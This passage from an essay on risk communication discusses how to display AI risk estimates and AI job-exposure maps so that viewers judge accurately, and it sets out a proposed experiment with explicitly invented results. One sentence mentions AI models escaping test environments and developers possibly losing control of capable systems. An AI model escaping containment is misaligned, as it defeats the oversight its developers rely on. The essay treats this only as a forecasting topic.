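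Waiting will not do much to show which risk estimates are accurate, either. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 1% and another at 10%. If the century passes safely, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates.

A risk with no observed frequency is not necessarily small. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public arguments about extreme risks, quotes a *Washington Post* article that dismissed extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". Every unprecedented event is hypothetical until it happens, so the phrase fits dangers that materialise as well as those that don't.

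Researchers can check whether people's estimates are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without knowing the true risk. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100, and a detailed story can't be more likely than its ending. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The ending may be more likely, because other routes could lead to it. If a vivid scenario made people rate its particular route as more likely than the general outcome, it would be distorting their judgment.

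Coherence also limits how much repeated warnings should add up. Someone who starts at 10% and hears an argument that is twice as likely to hold in a dangerous world as in a safe one should move to 18%. Ten independent arguments of that strength would take them past 99%. But a commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the list behind AI Impacts' polls, objected that its arguments are not independent, so their strengths should not simply be multiplied. The same applies to ten stories about one kind of disaster.

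People can easily be coherent without being right, for example by answering 0% to every question. Checking for coherence is useful for catching bad measurements, such as the shift AI Impacts found when it replaced a text box with buttons. Any change caused by a display would need to be larger than that shift to mean much.

Researchers could test whether people know what experts think by asking them for the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction, and for the share of researchers who put it above 10%, then scoring the answers against the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A frightening display might make people think that nearly all experts expect extinction, and a reassuring one that almost none do. The test wouldn't show whether people judge the risk itself correctly, because the experts could all be wrong, and its results would depend on whom the survey counts as an expert.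 Only 1,321 of the survey's 2,778 researchers answered the version of the question that these figures come from, because the question was worded in several ways.

Forecasts that resolve soon can be scored. Researchers could ask people, before and after they see METR's chart, to estimate the chance that some model will pass a given horizon within a year, then check the answers twelve months later. With enough such questions, they could measure calibration in the ordinary sense. METR's note already includes a dated forecast of this kind, a horizon of 167 working hours by 2030 if the long-run trend holds.

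The weakness is that these questions are far from the one people care about, the chance of catastrophe. Two people could agree on every future dot on the chart and still put that chance at 5% and 70%, because they disagree about whether developers can keep capable systems under control. Forecasts of incidents, such as how many models will escape a test environment next year, are closer to the question of catastrophe. An organisation could count those incidents if laboratories had to report them, as one of the policies in Engagious' script would require. But even perfect forecasts of incidents would not show how often an escape leads to something irreversible.

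## How should AI risk be displayed if the aim is accurate judgment?

People who publish displays of AI risk have to choose a design now, mostly using evidence from other topics. Their choice also depends on the display's purpose, which designers disagree about.

### Should a display inform or persuade?

Scientists often hear that they should be persuasive and tell stories. Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, warn that this often works but has dangers. Their case against it runs roughly as follows:

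1. Members of the public should make up their own minds about a risk.
2. To do so they need evidence from a trustworthy source, and trustworthiness depends on expertise, honesty and good intentions.
3. Techniques for winning people over, such as neat stories and selected findings, put honesty and intentions in doubt.
4. A display should therefore present the evidence fully, including what nobody knows, without steering viewers to a decision.

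The link between persuasion and dishonesty is the weakest step in the argument, because a designer can add colour or a photograph without leaving out any data. The claim about trust has some support. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) cites research in which people trusted balanced information more. Blastland and colleagues admit that communicators who don't want to change beliefs or behaviour can hardly tell whether they have succeeded. Where a benchmark exists, communicators could measure whether people's estimates became more accurate.

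Other designers reply that plain displays are not neutral either. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2022), in *Affective Learning Objectives for Communicative Visualizations*, point out that every designer chooses what to count, which colours to use and how to word the title, and that viewers often mistake the result for an objective record. Combined with the lake researchers' claim that people underrate slow change, this gives an argument for vividness:

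1. Every display influences its viewers, including a plain one.
2. People underrate dangers that are slow or rare.
3. Vivid features raise people's estimates.
4. Vivid features therefore bring estimates of these dangers closer to the truth.

Restrained charts can also influence people. Lan and colleagues describe two plain charts of American unemployment from *The New York Times*. A blue one showed the rate falling under the Democrats, and a red one presented it as persistently high, as a Republican might see it. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues assigned about 1,000 people to one of four displays of the same forecasts during the 2022 American elections. None used alarming pictures, but people who saw a pair of shaded intervals rated their intention to vote up to 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a single plot of dots.

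But a display can influence people without misleading them. Linear and logarithmic charts of COVID-19 deaths both influenced viewers, but those who saw the linear chart were twice as likely to pick the right week. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can test which design helps people find it, so the lack of a neutral display is not a reason to prefer a vivid one.

### Does the public underrate AI risk?

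The argument for vividness also needs evidence that the audience underrates the specific risk being displayed, because people do not generally underrate rare dangers. In experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues, they overestimated deaths from rare causes.

The evidence on whether people underestimate the risks of AI is mixed. Most German workers underestimated how many of their occupation's tasks a machine could do, but American workers' fears of losing their jobs to generative AI exceeded what data on job postings and layoffs supported. In AI Impacts' main poll, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, before people read any arguments, was about twice the median AI researcher's answer to a similar question. The researchers may be wrong, but these figures don't show that the public is complacent. Vivid features don't reliably raise risk estimates either, as the experiment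 on imagined terror attacks found.

Raising everyone's estimate can do harm even when most people underrate a risk. Suppose the benchmark for a risk is 10%, three-quarters of viewers guess 5% and the rest guess 30%. If a vivid display adds five points to every guess, most viewers are now exactly right, but the others are 25 points too high instead of 20. The average error falls from 8.75 points to 6.25, while the mean squared error rises from about 0.012 to 0.016. Whether the display helped depends on how much a smaller number of large errors matters compared with many small ones.

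Campaigners can accept all this, because accuracy is not their main aim. Of the 61 emotional designs that Lan and colleagues catalogued, 11 were meant to advocate something. Kim Rees, co-founder of the design firm Periscopic, which made an animated graphic of American gun deaths, said, "We need people to react." Campaigners reason that a danger is serious enough to justify action and that feeling moves people to act. The first claim is about the size of the risk, so they need a benchmark too.

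Another argument for emotion is decency. Lan and colleagues cite a critic who called plain charts of deaths "cruel pies" because they ignored the people who had died. Someone could agree and still want viewers to learn the right number from the chart.

Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that designers state their goals in sentences beginning "The viewer will". For an AI jobs map, the goal might be "The viewer will estimate how employment among programmers has changed" or "The viewer will support a retraining scheme". Only the first goal can be scored for accuracy. Printing the goal beside the map would also warn viewers when the map was meant to persuade them.

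### Show the whole group

If accuracy is the goal, good evidence supports showing the unharmed as well as the harmed. In a review of research on health risks, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues found that grids showing only the people affected change how likely a harm seems and how people feel about it. Writing a chance as "1 in X" and adding anecdotes also have an effect. The evidence that such choices change behaviour is much weaker.

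It is less clear that a grid of the whole group works better than a sentence such as "3 out of 100". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on bone fractures, cites studies in which grids improved calibration. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women*, a randomised survey, a grid of 100 human figures was the format people most often read correctly. But in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, an experiment on cancer survival rates, 42% of the women who read a block of text answered all four detailed questions correctly, compared with 30% of those who saw a grid. With about 80 women in each group, that difference could be chance. Designers should probably include the whole group in some form, without assuming that it needs a picture.

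An AI catastrophe that affected everyone would leave no unharmed group to draw, so a grid would have to represent possible futures. Five shaded squares out of 100 would then mean a 5% chance of catastrophe, but viewers could easily read them as five deaths per 100 people. When Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 people about draft election displays, 12 mistook marks such as dots for votes, districts or polls. The final versions therefore stated that one dot was one possible election outcome. A grid of futures would need a similar label, and nobody seems to have tested one for AI.

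The main evidence for showing rates instead of counts is the Georgia map experiment, but counts can mislead people about jobs too. If one occupation loses 20,000 of its 2 million jobs and another loses 5,000 of 50,000, the first has shrunk by 1% and the second by 10%. A map of totals would make the first look worse. Since maps of rates misled people about total cases, a jobs display should print the totals as well.

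### Put exposure beside what has happened

Viewers can learn little about job losses from an exposure score, so a map of scores should also show how employment has changed. No experiment has tested this pairing. The best reason to show both is that some German workers inferred job loss from a figure about tasks alone.

The two measures should also be visible together. *The Science of Visual Data Communication*, a review of research on charts, reports that people take in a display's overall pattern quickly but compare its parts slowly, and that good graphics do not overload memory. On Karpathy's site, viewers who switch from exposure to projected job growth have to remember one set of colours while looking at the other. A chart with exposure on one axis and projected job growth on the other would avoid this.

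Colouring a whole occupation a single shade also hides differences within it. According to Nightingale's *Divisive Dataviz*, people tend to assume there is no variation if a chart doesn't show any, and two-colour election maps made people think their votes mattered less. Someone whose occupation is shaded dark red might similarly conclude that all its workers face the same prospects. Adding small dots for different kinds of job within the occupation could prevent this, though the evidence is indirect.

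### Show uncertainty as a range

*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) reports that some news organisations show an election poll as a range instead of an exact percentage. Others omit uncertainty bands from charts of several parties because the bands overlap and make the lines hard to distinguish. A chart of many AI models would have the same problem.

Communicators also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one, people read an estimate of British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 among people who saw only the estimate, 4.31 among those who also saw a range, and 3.51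 among those told that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Pooling four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) and barely affected trust in the source (d = −0.03). The vague sentence lowered both more (d = −0.55 and −0.21). A slight loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since the range shows that the number is uncertain.

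*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also found, among 10,519 people in 12 countries, that giving COVID-19 figures as a range did little harm to public trust. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, had a similar result and included projections of future deaths, which are closer to AI forecasts. But the paper also cites a study in which giving a projected death toll as a range reduced people's general trust in scientists.

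However, a range may not convey how uncertain a figure is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of uncertainty did not change significantly. Viewers might therefore respond similarly to "4% to 6%" and "1% to 50%", so a display of AI forecasts should state that the range is unusually wide. Calling the figure "estimated" is not enough, because that word alone did not make people see a number as uncertain.

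These ranges came from statistical margins, while AI forecasts vary mainly because experts disagree. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest evidence on showing a spread of opinion. In the study, 483 American Democrats and Republicans guessed how much members of the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they guessed far too high. A control group then saw no data, while the other groups saw their guesses beside the other party's true average. One of these groups also saw a band covering 75% of that party's answers, and another also saw a dot for every answer.

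People who saw the dots remembered the data most accurately. Both they and the people who saw only the average expressed less support for such acts themselves than the control group did. The band had a weaker effect. This suggests showing the 2023 survey of AI researchers as dots, so viewers could see both the cluster of low answers and the few very high ones.

People can also treat uncertainty as a reason to ignore a correction. Markant and colleagues cite an experiment in which a caveat about the uncertainty of polls removed the correction's effect on people's own views. An honest display of expert disagreement may therefore change fewer minds than a single confident number, and designers who want accurate judgment have to accept that.

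### Animate possible outcomes

Animation can show uncertainty too. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 288 people data on two chemicals in vials of seawater and asked how often a vial would contain more of chemical B than chemical A. Some saw averages with error bars, which mark the range covering 95% of vials. Others saw violin plots, shapes that are wider where values are more common. The rest saw an animation that showed a new vial every 0.4 seconds.

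| Correct answer | Average miss with error bars (points) | With violin plots | With animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 38 | 37 | 11 |
| 76% | 42 | 35 | 13 |
| 96% | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| 85% (the two chemicals rise and fall together) | 60 | 63 | 10 |

The animation reduced errors by at least 60% in every case. It did worse when people estimated the average level of one chemical that varied a lot from vial to vial. This suggests animating forecasts about AI when viewers need to compare two uncertain outcomes, such as whether translators or accountants will lose more jobs.

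Animation is less suitable for unlikely catastrophes because viewers may not see one, just as people who sample a fund's returns can miss a rare crash. Viewers watched a median of 89 frames, too few to be sure of seeing an outcome with a 1% chance. A still grid of possible futures would be safer.

### Ask for a guess, and name an action

Asking viewers to guess before they see the figure has better support than most of these choices, because the accuracy-feedback studies found that it can lower guesses that are too high and raise guesses that are too low. It suits figures such as recent changes in employment or what the median AI researcher believes, but not the chance of catastrophe, because the "correct" answer would be an opinion, like the workers' guesses that Golin and Rauh presented as corrections.

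Research on fear appeals provides good evidence that naming an action people can take gets them to act, but little evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate. The German workers who learned their own exposure saw no scores for other occupations, so a jobs display could list a few that use similar skills, with their pay, training costs and recent job growth. Blastland and colleagues recommend presenting benefits and harms in the same way, which would keep the list from overselling those occupations.

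### A test for an AI jobs display

Researchers could test several of these choices at once by randomly assigning workers to one of three displays of the same 40 large occupations. The first group would get a table of each occupation's exposure score and its employment change over the past year. The second would get a map like Karpathy's, with rectangles coloured by exposure and the employment change printed inside. The third would get the same map after guessing the employment change for six occupations and seeing each guess beside the official figure.

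Everyone then closes the display and types an estimate of the past year's employment change for several other occupations. Participants have had no feedback on these occupations, so their estimates test whether they learned more than six answers. The questions should cover employment changes from all causes, since official statistics do not separate the jobs lost to AI. Participants also rate their concern about AI and jobs from 0 to 10, and answer everything again three weeks later without the display.

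The researchers should choose occupations in which exposure and job change do not line up. Anyone who reads the colours as job losses will then make predictable mistakes, as in these invented results:

| | Official figure | Table | Coloured map | Map with guesses and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, growing | +3% | 0% | −8% | +1% |
| High exposure, shrinking | −6% | −4% | −12% | −5% |
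| Low exposure, growing | +4% | +1% | +1% | +3% |
| Low exposure, shrinking | −5% | −3% | −1% | −4% |
| Average miss (points) | | 2.5 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Gap between growing and shrinking occupations (points) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Gap between low and high exposure (points) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Concern (0–10) | | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |

In this example the coloured map distorts judgment. Its viewers' estimates are off by more than twice as much as those of people who read the table, and they think highly exposed occupations have done 10 points worse than the others, when the real gap is 1 point. Their higher concern alone would not show distortion, because the map could have made the subject more salient without changing their estimates. If it had lowered every estimate by the same amount, that would be an overall shift.

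The map with feedback improves judgment, because its viewers make more accurate estimates and are better at telling growing occupations from shrinking ones. This is true whether their concern rises or falls. But guessing also takes time and effort, which might explain the improvement, so a fourth group that guessed before seeing the table would show whether the map contributed anything.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about a third of the participants dropped out between the first survey and the last, roughly a month later. With similar dropout, the three-group test would need nearly 1,800 people at the start. The researchers should also publish their predictions in advance, because with this many outcomes, at least one could favour the map by chance.

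If the feedback group is more accurate on the first day but no better than the table group at the three-week follow-up, the display has only helped people remember some figures briefly. For a lasting effect, a newspaper might then have to repeat the quiz whenever new employment figures came out.
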